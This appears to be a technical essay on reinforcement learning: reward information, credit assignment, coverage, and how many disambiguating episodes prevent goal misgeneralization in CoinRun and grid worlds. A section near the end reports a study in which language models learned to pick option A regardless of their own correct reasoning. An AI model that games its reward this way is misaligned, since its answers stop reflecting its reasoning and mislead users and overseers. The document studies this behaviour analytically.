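*sft v rl* (2025), a short reply to Thinking Machines, makes the related point that a labelled success can supply a language model with log₂(1/α) bits, where α is the model's success rate, so rarer successes can supply more. If the model trains on its own successful attempts, the information per attempt falls back to a constant. Every token in such an attempt serves as a label, but the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which attempts were selected.

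### Information sparsity

The entropy of a reward doesn't depend on how many actions came before it, so it leaves out the difficulty of finding the deciding action. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure that includes it. For each state s and action a, they compare the distribution of returns Z after that action with the distribution of returns from that state in general. Averaging over the states and actions of the current policy gives

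I(A; Z | S) = average of D_KL( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) ),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This is the *mutual information* between actions and returns, given the state: how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the return. The advantage compares only the averages of the same two distributions. Arumugam and colleagues call an environment *information-sparse* if this quantity is below a small threshold for every policy with which training might begin.

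Suppose the action at the coin alone determines the return in a disambiguating level of 200 steps. An agent that takes the coin half the time gets 1 bit at that step and none elsewhere, an average of 0.005 bits per step. If it takes the coin 1% of the time, the average is 0.0004 bits. Training on ordinary levels can therefore make disambiguating levels information-sparse by making the agent less likely to take the coin. An untrained agent that jumps about at random might touch the coin in 10% of attempts, and training it to run straight for the right-hand end removes most of those contacts.

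Arumugam and colleagues use a simple example to show that sparse rewards are not themselves the problem. Adding a constant to the reward at every step gives the agent constant non-zero rewards, but it raises every return by the same amount, so the differences between actions stay the same and the agent learns nothing new. This holds only if all episodes have the same length. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the level, so a bonus at every step would favour an agent that delays. A reward for getting closer to the goal is more useful, because each action then affects the return. In an ordinary CoinRun level, however, it would speed up learning without helping the agent distinguish the coin from the right-hand end.

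### Choosing between two known goals

Suppose a learner knows that the reward is for reaching either the coin or the right-hand end, and considers the two equally likely. It observes one episode in which the agent runs past a coin in the middle, reaches the end and gets no reward. The agent would have been rewarded if the end were the goal, so the goal must be the coin. The episode has given the learner the one bit of information it lacked, even though the agent never took the coin.

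Policy-gradient methods learn almost nothing from the same episode, which is why the update from a label was 100 times as large as the average update from reward in the earlier calculation. That factor comes from the update rule, not from a lack of information in the episode, since a learner that knows one of two actions must be right can infer the right one from a failure.

The reward reveals less when there are more possible actions. If 16 actions are equally likely to be the right one, a label identifying the right action supplies 4 bits. The reward from trying one action supplies 0.34 bits on average, because a failure rules out only that action.

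Failures unrelated to the choice of goal also weaken the evidence. Suppose the learner initially gives the right-hand end a 98% probability of being the goal and the coin 2%, the agent always runs past the coin, and it dies before reaching the end in half of its attempts. If the learner sees only the returns, each zero doubles the odds in favour of the coin, because a zero is certain if the coin is the goal and 50% likely if the end is. After six zeros the coin is the more likely goal, and after ten its probability is about 95%. A learner that can also see whether the agent died needs only one attempt that reaches the end to identify the goal.

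This ideal learner starts with a list of possible goals, which a neural network trained by policy gradients does not have. The agent's behaviour on ordinary levels also fits many other goals, such as reaching walls or reaching coins beside walls. If 20 separate features might matter, there are about a million combinations. If all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 20 bits, and so at least 20 success-or-failure episodes on average.

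### Selecting a policy by its returns

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) carried out a search of this kind in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, using networks that learn to copy an expert's recorded actions. If a driving video shows a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, a network trained on it may learn to brake only when the light is on. That works on the recordings but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network brakes. They created the same problem in standard control tasks by adding the previous action to the network's input.

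They then trained one network that could act on any chosen subset of its input features. With n features there are 2^n subsets, each defining a different policy. To find the right one, they picked a subset, ran its policy for an episode and recorded only the total reward. They used linear regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to that reward, and favoured features with high estimates when picking the next subset.

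MountainCar, a task where a car must climb out of a valley, had 3 features and therefore 8 possible subsets of them. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had 14 features and 16,384 subsets. In both tasks, after tens of episodes, the search identified the correct features and performed nearly as well as networks trained without the misleading feature. On Hopper, an established method that learns by matching its behaviour to the expert's needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. Selecting one of 16,384 subsets takes 14 bits, so the search gained not far from one bit per episode, although these returns can take many values and could in principle carry more.

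De Haan and colleagues also tried selecting the subset using labels instead of rewards, by asking the expert for the right action in chosen situations. Selecting it by episode returns led to better final performance, and the expert's labels didn't help on the Atari games they tested. They suggest that agreement with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

Their explanation supports a common reply to the bits-per-episode argument. Much of the information in a text concerns phrasing, which may not affect whether a task succeeds. A reward supplies at most a bit or so, but all of it concerns success. A few relevant bits can change a model's behaviour more than many irrelevant ones, especially if the model already has the necessary skills. This argument is good for learning a task but weaker for choosing between two goals. In an ordinary level, the reward depends on whether the agent survived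 the enemies and obstacles, which is relevant to success but does not help distinguish the coin from the right-hand end as the goal.

The search had advantages that a CoinRun agent lacks. The network had learned all the candidate policies from the expert's recordings before these episodes began, so the search only had to use the returns to select one. Relying on the previous action hurt performance whenever the network acted for itself, so any episode could help separate good subsets from bad ones, while only 2% of CoinRun episodes might. The method also needed separate features. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs, the average return after 30 episodes was −145, compared with −137 for separate inputs.

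### Working out the reward from episode totals

If an episode's reward is a sum of separate contributions, a learner can sometimes work them out without a list of goals. In the Keys and Chests game, suppose a key is worth k and a chest c, both unknown, and there is no discounting. In an ordinary level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent collects the 3 keys, opens 3 chests and gets a reward of 3, so 3k + 3c = 3. A chest could be worth 1 and a key 0, or the other way round, and more episodes of this kind only give the same equation. In a disambiguating level with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent collects all the keys, opens the chests and again gets 3, so 10k + 3c = 3. Together, the two equations give k = 0 and c = 1, so this one episode settles the question even though the agent collected keys it didn't need.

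In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) apply this idea to any environment with S states and A actions. The agent sees each state and action in an episode, but only the total reward. Each episode therefore gives one noisy equation in the S × A unknown rewards, which the method estimates by least squares. To explore, the agent favours policies that might be good given what it still doesn't know.

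Efroni and colleagues bound the *regret*, the total reward the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. If the agent knows how its actions change the state, the regret is at most of order S × A × H × √K for episodes of H steps. The average loss per episode then shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The algorithm with this bound requires a calculation that is impractical in general. A practical version, which also learns how actions change the state, has a bound of order S² × A^1.5 × H^1.5 × √K. With rewards visible at every step, the best achievable regret is of order H × √(SAK). Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of this gap is unavoidable.

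REINFORCE can use the same reward totals, but in environments that are hard to explore, the number of samples it needs may grow exponentially with episode length. Both methods receive identical feedback, so the difference comes from how they use it. One conjecture is that adding an exploration bonus would let REINFORCE avoid this exponential growth.

### The coverage condition

A result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, applies to much larger environments. They consider learning from n recorded episodes with only a total reward for each. Their method fits a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the totals, and then gives these estimated step rewards to a standard algorithm. For total rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting error in a policy's estimated return is at most of order

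H^1.5 × √(C × log(N/δ) / n),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The number of candidates matters only through its logarithm, as it does when we count bits. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in H, as long as C is bounded.

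C measures *coverage*, or how well the recorded episodes represent what another policy would do. For a policy π it is

C = max over all steps, states and actions of d_π(s, a) / d_data(s, a),

where d_π(s, a) is the probability that π reaches state s at that step and takes action a, and d_data(s, a) is the same probability for the policy that produced the recordings. The basic version of the result needs a bound on C for every policy under consideration, and a more cautious version needs it only for the best one.

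The condition compares single actions, so it is much easier to meet than one that compares whole episodes. Suppose an episode has 10 choices between two equally likely actions, and earlier choices don't affect later states. A policy that always takes the first action produces its episode 1,024 times as often as the recordings do, but takes each single action only twice as often. Comparing single actions is enough because errors in the estimated rewards can't easily cancel in every episode. Two errors might cancel in one episode, but other recorded episodes pass through the same state and continue differently, and there the errors would show up in the total.

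Rare disambiguating behaviour can meet the condition, but the learner may then need many episodes. Suppose 2% of levels have the coin in the middle and the recorded agent takes it in 1% of them. A policy that always takes the coin does so 100 times as often in those levels, so C is at least 100. The 2% doesn't affect this ratio, because both policies play the same mixture of levels, but it does affect how accurate the learner must be. With a reward gap of 1, the proxy policy loses only 0.02 on average, so the learner has to estimate returns to within about 0.02. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed grows as C divided by the square of the permitted error. That gives 100/0.0004 = 250,000 episodes, 5,000 of them disambiguating, before including factors for episode length and the number of candidate rewards. Far fewer could be enough without noise.

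C is also a maximum, so the least covered action determines it. If one coin sits on a high platform and the agent reaches it once in 10,000 attempts, C is at least 10,000 for a policy that always reaches it. If the agent never takes a coin in the middle of a level, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Rewards at every step would not help, since the agent would still never see the reward for taking that coin. CoinRun agents already receive their reward at the step where they touch the coin, so their problem is poor coverage, not the missing step rewards that Jia and colleagues show how to recover.

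Coverage is sufficient for learning but not always necessary. The learner with two candidate goals identified the right one from an agent that never took the coin, because it could infer the coin's value from the value of the end. In a larger set of candidates, some will assign the same rewards to everything the agent has tried but different rewards to the coin.

The condition is much harder to meet for language models. If the state is all the text so far, two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues point out that covering single actions then amounts to covering whole episodes. After 20 choices between two equally likely continuations, C can be about a million.

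### When totals cost more

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) analyze tasks where each of an episode's H steps can earn a reward between 0 and 1. A learner that sees only the total reward needs about H⁴/ε² recorded episodes to come within ε of the best return, ignoring coverage and logarithms, and no method can do better in the worst case. With step rewards, the corresponding lower limit is H³/ε², which is smaller by a factor of 200 when episodes have 200 steps. Their hard case is a fixed sequence of states with two actions at each, so it involves no exploration or unpredictable surroundings.

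The number of episodes a learner needs can grow exponentially with episode length if the total reward is not a sum of rewards for each step. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which an episode of H steps succeeds only if every step does. They prove that a learner may need more than 2^(H−2) recorded episodes to get within 1/8 of the best policy, even though C is at most 2. For only 20 steps, that is 262,144 episodes. Almost every recorded episode is labelled a failure, and the label doesn't show which step was wrong. We could turn the total into a sum by including in the state whether all steps so far had succeeded, and giving the reward at the end. But the recordings would almost never contain the state in which all steps had succeeded, so coverage would fail instead.

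In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) derives another case where the number of episodes needed grows exponentially, for tasks in which later steps gradually blur the effect of earlier ones. If each step keeps at most a fraction η of the statistical signal, an action k steps before the outcome leaves at most η^k of it. In an example with η = 0.85 and 10,000 episodes, the outcome is informative about actions up to about 47 steps back, and each further 14 steps requires about ten times as many episodes. Emadi argues that critics with nearly constant predictions for early steps may be making the best possible use of such data. This limit should matter for an agent that can undo a wrong click in a web shop. It matters less in CoinRun if the agent can't go back for the coin, because no later action blurs the effect of missing it.

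An agent that chooses its own episodes can improve its coverage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that uses only each episode's total reward and needs about C_cov × H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. C_cov is the best coverage that any set of recordings could achieve in that environment, so it doesn't depend on how the agent currently behaves. In each round, the agent acts on a combination of rewards and predicted returns that fits the data reasonably well and has a high predicted return. As long as the data don't rule out that a coin in the middle of a level is worth 10, the agent has a reason to touch one.

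Even this approach has limits. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. The number of episodes needed to learn the task from total rewards grows exponentially with d, while about d²/ε² episodes are enough if the agent sees the reward for each step. They also show that fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can leave the agent stuck where it collects no useful data. Ordinary policy-gradient training does not direct the agent toward untested possibilities.

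## What goal misgeneralization experiments show about the number of episodes needed

By the calculations so far, an agent needs anywhere from one to a few hundred thousand disambiguating episodes. Experiments narrow this range somewhat. Papers usually report the share of training levels that can separate the two goals, but we can convert these shares into rough counts using the lengths of the training runs.

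### Two percent in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared at a random spot. They measured how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and went on to the end of the level. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. They didn't test any share between zero and 2%, so a smaller one might have been enough.

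Agents sometimes pick up coins by accident, and the researchers estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. An agent that misses visible coins as often as invisible ones shows no sign of having learned anything about them. But even the agent whose training coins were always at the end missed fewer visible coins than this baseline. It apparently already had a weak tendency to go for coins, which disambiguating levels could then strengthen.

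The agents trained for 200 million steps on a fixed set of 100,000 levels. If an episode lasts 200 steps on average, that makes a million episodes. With the coin moved in 2% of levels, about 20,000 of those episodes were disambiguating, and the agent played each of the 2,000 levels with a moved coin about ten times. The 2% result is good evidence that tens of thousands of disambiguating episodes are enough in CoinRun, but little evidence about whether a few hundred would be.

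These episodes may also have had to correct two separate mistakes, one in the policy and one in the critic. Langosco and colleagues took an agent trained without moved coins and put it in levels where it could walk through the end wall. It walked through all 114 times it reached the wall. But its critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, and an agent acting on those values would have stayed there. The policy had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, although both had trained on the same rewards. Correcting only the critic might therefore leave the policy still moving right, at least for a while.

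### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares, from 0.001% to 10%, in three grid worlds: the maze with cheese in the corner, the Keys and Chests game, and Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese on a Dish, the maze contains a piece of cheese and a dish, and only the cheese gives a reward. The cheese and dish are in the same place in ordinary levels and usually apart in disambiguating ones. Touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that reaches the dish first gets no reward.

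The experiments' ordinary training method, *domain randomization*, generates new levels for every update from a fixed mixture. Agents trained this way misgeneralized until the share of disambiguating levels reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those thresholds, they still did well on ordinary levels in all three worlds. On disambiguating levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so they could find their way around but were not pursuing the true goal.

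Each update used 128 steps in each of 256 parallel environments. A run of 200 million steps therefore covered about 1.56 million levels, and the 400-million-step runs for Keys and Chests covered twice as many. Episodes last at most 128 steps and often end sooner, so the number of episodes was probably higher.

| Experiment | Share at which ordinary training generalized well | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
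| CoinRun | 2%, the smallest share tried | 20,000 episodes in 2,000 levels |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | at least 16,000 episodes |
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | at least 160,000 episodes |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | at least 310,000 episodes |

These are counts of episodes in which the goals could call for different behavior, and some of those episodes taught the agent nothing. For example, walls made the cheese unreachable in about 7% of the mazes with randomly placed cheese. The counts are still large. In Cheese in the Corner, a 1% share would have supplied at least 16,000 disambiguating episodes, which was not enough. Waterbirds has only 240 minority pictures in total, although supervised training reuses each one many times.

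### Count or share?

Work on supervised learning did not settle whether the number of minority examples or their share of the data matters more. An experiment in Cheese on a Dish gives a hint for reinforcement learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. With 0.1% disambiguating levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. Extra training helped less as the share got smaller, and at these smaller shares even the longest runs did not stop the misgeneralization.

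The number of disambiguating levels roughly accounts for these results. A share of 0.1% supplies about 1,600 such levels in the short run, which failed, and about 11,700 in the long run, close to the 15,600 with which a 1% share succeeded in the short run. A share of 0.01% supplies only about 1,200 in the long run, fewer than the 1,600 that were too few in the short run. In this one world, the ordinary episodes may therefore not have cancelled what the agent learned from the disambiguating ones. The evidence is thin because each setting had only three runs and the shares differ by large factors, so a moderate effect of the share could easily go unnoticed.

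The same count doesn't apply to other worlds, since Cheese in the Corner needed about ten times as many levels as Cheese on a Dish. It may not apply to the same maze encoded differently. In the main experiments, the agent's input used six layers to mark the dish's position and one to mark the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the dish also had one layer, all the training methods were fairly robust even with very small shares of disambiguating levels. Adding layers for the dish made ordinary training much more prone to misgeneralize. The rewards and the length limit were the same in each case, so no count based on rewards alone could have predicted the difference.

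Credit assignment might also explain why the corner maze was harder. When a mouse touches the dish and gets nothing, the episode ends, and the critic's prediction drops from nearly 1 to zero at that step. The runs used the same discount and λ as CoinRun, so a wrong turn ten steps earlier receives about 59% of the resulting error. In the corner maze, the episode continues after the mouse reaches the corner. If the critic kept predicting a reward for another 100 steps, only about 0.5% of the error would reach the step when the mouse arrived, and less would reach the wrong turn. This is a conjecture, because the critic might quickly learn that an empty corner is worth little.

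A direct test would hold the share of disambiguating levels fixed and vary the delay before the reward. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran one. Their worlds differ in length, but also in the size of the reward gap, how visible the proxy is and how hard the task is. So the table fits the prediction that longer episodes require more repetitions, but it isn't much evidence for it. CoinRun levels are probably longer than these mazes, yet CoinRun needed a smaller share of disambiguating levels than two of the three grid worlds.

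### Why three rewards were no better than one

The result for Keys and Chests is surprising at first, because the agent can earn up to three rewards in an episode, and frequent rewards should make it easier to learn which actions lead to reward. The limit is three in both kinds of level because one has only three keys and the other has only three chests.

But most of these rewards don't help distinguish the goals. An agent that hoards keys usually gets the same three rewards, only later, so its return is lower only by a small discount. Each reward also reinforces the key pickups that came before it, and three of those pickups were necessary. The mistake is going out of the way for a key when the agent already has enough, so the network has to learn to treat the fourth key differently from the first.

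In ordinary levels, taking every key is nearly always right, because chests outnumber keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents in their version of the game may have learned to value keys because keys were less sparse than the rewards for chests. When keys became plentiful, those agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half the keys had no use. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in a corner of the screen that show what the agent is carrying. More frequent rewards can thus speed up learning of the task while the difference between the goals remains small and rare.

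### Replaying levels where the agent falls short

If disambiguating levels are rare, a training method can search for them and use them more often. This doesn't require knowing the proxy goal, because the method can search for levels with high *regret*, which here means how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible return in a single level. An agent that ignores a coin worth 9 has a regret of 9 in that level and almost none in an ordinary one.

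Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training this way would work under ideal conditions. They consider an adversary that always picks the mixture of levels on which the agent's average regret is highest. If a policy comes within ε of the lowest regret achievable against this adversary, it loses at most ε on any mixture of levels, including one of only disambiguating levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when disambiguating levels are rare enough to neglect.

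They tested two practical approximations. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it generates new levels, plays them to estimate the agent's regret, and stores those with the highest estimates. In other rounds it trains the agent on stored levels. ACCEL also edits copies of stored levels by adding or removing walls or moving the starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a disambiguating one, but once ACCEL had found a disambiguating level, they could produce many variants of it.

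Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return, which is usually unknown. One version of each method computed it exactly, for example from the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, this meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for every level. The other version used the highest return the agent had achieved in the level.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized well with 1% disambiguating levels, where ordinary training had failed. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every non-zero share of disambiguating levels tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, a run of 200 million training steps in one of the mazes would have generated only about 16 disambiguating levels. This doesn't mean that 16 episodes are enough, because the agent trained on those levels and their edited copies far more than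 16 times. But it suggests that a handful of original levels can supply enough variety, and that the main obstacle in ordinary training is how rarely the agent trains on such levels.

Replay lets the agent train on a disambiguating level many times, as supervised learning does with a minority picture. Regret-based selection also keeps a level in the store only while the agent does badly on it compared with other levels. Generating and scoring levels roughly doubled the computing time for each run. But in Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training with seven and a half times as many steps still did worse than most of the regret-based methods at the smallest shares.

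Tests with other kinds of edit support the view that repetition matters. In one variant, each edited copy was an ordinary level unless it was made disambiguating, which happened with the same small probability as in the training mixture. ACCEL could still replay disambiguating levels but had trouble producing more of them, and it did worse. When edits could freely turn ordinary levels into disambiguating ones, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even though the original mixture contained no disambiguating levels.

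The methods failed most clearly when they had to estimate regret from experience. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the disambiguating levels there, so high returns are hard to reach by chance. The best return on record was therefore too low, and the method underestimated the agent's regret. In the simpler coin example, an agent that has never taken the coin in a level has a best return of 0 and a current return of 0, so its estimated regret is zero. The method starts replaying the level only after one accidental pickup raises the estimate to nearly 9.

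Selecting levels where the agent earns little doesn't work either, because a failure is useful for training only if some other behaviour would have succeeded. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels by low return instead of regret in Cheese in the Corner, the store filled with mazes in which walls blocked off the cheese. For most training mixtures, these mazes made up around 80% of the store, compared with about 18% of newly generated ordinary levels. The agents then did badly even on ordinary levels.

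### What ordinary episodes do in the meantime

Ordinary episodes may not be neutral early in training, although they were treated as neutral in the count of levels in Cheese on a Dish. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) model an agent as a mixture of fixed behaviours, where training changes only how often the agent uses each one. They prove that if two behaviours both earn the highest reward, and some others earn less, training keeps increasing the lead of whichever the agent used more at the start.

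An agent might head for the right-hand end in 60% of attempts, go for the coin in 30% and die in the other 10%. In ordinary levels, the first two behaviours earn 1 and the third earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9. The formula for softmax policies gives a push of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 toward the proxy, heading right, and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 toward the coin. Both behaviours become more common as dying becomes rarer, but the proxy gains faster only because the agent already does it more.

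If 2% of levels are disambiguating, with a gap of 1, the push toward the proxy is about 0.055 and the push toward the coin about 0.034, so the proxy's lead still grows. When the agent follows the proxy twice as often as it goes for the coin, that lead starts to shrink only once the agent dies in fewer than about 3% of attempts. The larger the lead, the lower this threshold. In this model, disambiguating episodes therefore begin to reverse the agent's preference only when it has nearly mastered the ordinary levels, and by then it is less likely to try the coin. The agent does eventually come to prefer the coin, because going for it earns slightly more on average. In real networks, training also changes the behaviours, so the thresholds are only illustrative.

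### Values learned first

Brown and Young studied more directly how early training affects what an agent learns later. In their 8 by 8 mazes, agents earned 1 for reaching the target object and lost 0.1 at each step that didn't reach it. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps. Of the 298 agents, 108 trained with only the target object in the maze. Twelve of these trained for one stage and 96 for two stages, whose goals could differ. The other 190 agents had at least one stage with a *distractor*, a second object that gave no reward. Brown and Young then had every agent choose between two objects, testing 276 pairs for 100 episodes each.

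Agents often kept preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The second stage never penalized that preference because it contained no blue objects or diamonds.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage taught the agent much less about the new goal. Some agents first learned to find a red object of another shape and then trained on red crosses. They came to value red more than before, but they valued crosses much less than agents trained only on red crosses, because they could already earn the reward by going to red objects. In some of these runs, reward did not drop when the goal changed.

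Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model of the agent's preferences. It gives each object a value v, computed from its features, and the probability that the agent reaches a goal object with that value is σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training changes the values of the goal's features in proportion to

(1 − τv) × σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)),

where τ is a constant fitted to the data. The last two factors are the p(1 − p) of the coin decision, so learning is slow when the agent hardly ever reaches the goal. The first factor shrinks as the goal's value rises and stops the learning at v = 1/τ. A further set of fitted numbers makes the agent learn faster about some features than others and lets learning about one feature spill over to another.

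A simplified version, in which the agent learns about all features equally fast and starts with values of zero, reproduces both effects. The fitted τ is about 0.7, so learning stops when the goal's value reaches about 1.43. Training on a red diamond splits this value equally, so red and diamonds each get 0.72. A red cross then starts with a value of 0.72, half the value at which learning stops. The second stage adds the other half, again split equally, so red rises to 1.07 and crosses reach only 0.36, compared with 0.72 without the first stage. The value of diamonds stays at 0.72.

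Adding a distractor changes the update somewhat as a disambiguating episode would. Let P_g be the probability that the agent reaches the goal first and P_d the probability that it reaches the distractor first. Apart from a common factor that includes P_g, the update raises the value of the goal's features by 1 − P_g and lowers the value of the distractor's features by P_d. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond, and the agent reaches them first in 30% and 60% of episodes. Before applying the common factor, the update is +0.7 for crosses and −0.6 for diamonds, but only +0.1 for red, which receives both changes. Most of the learning therefore goes to shape, the feature that distinguishes the two objects. But if the agent rarely reaches the goal first, the factor P_g makes the whole update weak.

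The model predicts the agents' choices fairly well. When fitted only to training sequences without distractors, it predicted the choices of agents trained with distractors almost as accurately as when fitted to all the data. A version that used only the last training stage did much worse. A version given both goals but not their order did nearly as well as the full model, so training order had only a small effect overall, although it could matter a lot when the goals shared a feature. Each agent was a single training run, and all used the same network design and algorithm. The tendency to follow shape more than colour may also depend on the set-up. Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

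These results suggest two problems with correcting an agent after it has learned to go right. First, ordinary levels no longer teach it much about coins, because it already gets their reward, so it has to learn about coins almost entirely from disambiguating levels. Second, rewarding it for the coin doesn't by itself reduce its preference for the right-hand end. That requires episodes in which it could go to either and loses reward by choosing the end. Brown and Young's distractors were present in every episode of a stage, so their experiments don't show how rare such episodes can be and still reduce that preference.

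### Late correction in language models

One example of late correction with plentiful disambiguating examples comes from a test with language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with GRPO. In one version of the training set, the right answer was always option A, so a model could earn the full reward either by solving the problem or by picking A, much as a CoinRun agent can go for the coin or for the wall.

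They then tested the models on new problems with the answers shuffled. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, close to chance. The same model got about 67% when trained on shuffled answers. The model that mostly chose A could still do some of the mathematics, since in 29% of cases its written reasoning reached the right number before it chose the wrong option. Some larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems and rarely defaulted to A, even though nothing in their training had distinguished solving the problem from choosing A. The number of disambiguating examples needed can therefore depend heavily on the model, and may be close to zero for some models.

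Mishra and colleagues next gave the biased models 200 further training steps with shuffled answers. About three quarters of these questions had the right answer in a position other than A, a far larger share than any of the thresholds from the grid worlds. Some models recovered well, such as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which almost completely stopped contradicting its own reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still contradicted its reasoning in 18% of cases on average, though the rate varied widely between runs.

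Recovery was weaker on questions from other subjects. After biased training, the smaller Qwen model chose A on roughly 72 to 80% of 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test that was not part of the training. After corrective training, two of its three runs still chose A on about 84%. Two runs of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters stayed at 76% and 72%. The sample is small, but the contrast with the mathematics problems is clear for these runs.

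A lack of exploration is a more likely cause of these failures than long delays, because the model chooses its option at the end of its answer, right before the reward. A model that picks A 99% of the time gets almost no reward on questions with a different answer. In most groups of attempts at such a question, every attempt fails, so the reward produces no update. The model's successes on the remaining quarter of the questions, where A is right, don't train it to stop picking A.

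## Counting disambiguating reward events instead of episodes

Mishra and colleagues' results suggest a weakness in counting disambiguating episodes. The count includes every episode in which pursuing the two goals could have earned different rewards, even if the model rarely tries the behaviour that would earn more. An alternative is to count only the times when the rewards actually differed.

An observed reward is a *disambiguating reward event* when the goal the agent pursued makes it differ from what the learner compares it with. A group of eight attempts at a CoinRun level supplies an event if the agent takes the coin in one attempt and runs past it in the other seven, but not if it runs past the coin in all eight. The group also supplies no event if the agent heads for the coin in all eight attempts and an enemy kills it in one, because the rewards then differ for a reason unrelated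 to the goal.

A learner with a critic compares each reward with the critic's prediction, so missing a single coin counts as an event if the critic predicted a reward. These events stop once the critic has learned to predict no reward for that level.

### An example with 10,000 tasks

In an illustrative training set of 10,000 tasks, 2% are disambiguating, and the agent attempts each task eight times. A supervised training set of the same size, with the same share of minority examples, would supply 200 corrections per pass. If the agent takes the coin in 1% of attempts, only about 15 of the 200 disambiguating tasks will include both attempts that take the coin and attempts that miss it. If it takes the coin in half of its attempts, about 198 will.

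These events are not all equally useful, so each needs a weight:

weighted count = sum over all events of f × c.

Here f is the share of the variance in a group's rewards that comes from the choice of goal. With a gap of 1, taking the coin in one of eight attempts produces a variance of 7/64, or about 0.11. If luck with enemies adds another 0.11, f is 0.5. The number of repetitions needed to average out noise grows with its variance, so two such events count as one event without noise. With a gap of 0.1 and the same luck, f is about 0.01.

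The other weight, c, is the deciding action's share of the credit. If a method gives equal credit to ten equally uncertain actions, and all ten change the same network parameters, c is 0.1. For a learner with a critic, a rough equivalent of c is the fraction of the reward gap that appears in the deciding action's advantage. That fraction was about 9% in the invented episode where the agent passed the coin 80 steps too early.

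The table assumes a gap of 1, an unrelated variance of 0.11 and ten equally uncertain actions.

| Chance of taking the coin | Groups with an event | Weighted for noise | Weighted for noise and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 114 | 62 | 6 |
| 50% | 198 | 131 | 13 |

The total is below 200 in every row, because a task produces at most one event per pass and neither weight can exceed 1. Perfect credit assignment would raise the values in the last column to match those in the column before it, but would not produce more events.

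Noise still matters with optimizers that rescale their updates, such as Adam. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, point out that under Adam a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about one learning rate per step. After 400 steps, a parameter driven only by noise has typically moved only about 5% as far. A few events that push a parameter in a consistent direction can therefore move it further than many events that push it in random directions.

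### Repeated events from one task

Twenty events from one level usually teach less than twenty from different levels, because they share the same platforms, enemies and background. Researchers who sample students by seminar group or patients by medical practice have a similar problem. If they sample m people from each group, and r is the correlation between members of the same group, those m people count as

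m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the denominator as the factor by which such a study must enlarge its sample, and puts most correlations between 0 and 0.2. As *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes, if all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be no point in measuring more than one.

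By this formula, 20 events with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Further events from the same level would add little, because the total cannot exceed 1/r, or 2. With a correlation of 0.1, the same 20 events would count as about 6.9.

Emadi applies the formula to repeated attempts at one task. On grade-school mathematics problems, the outcomes of a language model's attempts had an average correlation of about 0.49, and 16 attempts were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. But a model normally samples its attempts at a given problem independently, so this correlation may mostly come from some problems being easy and others hard.

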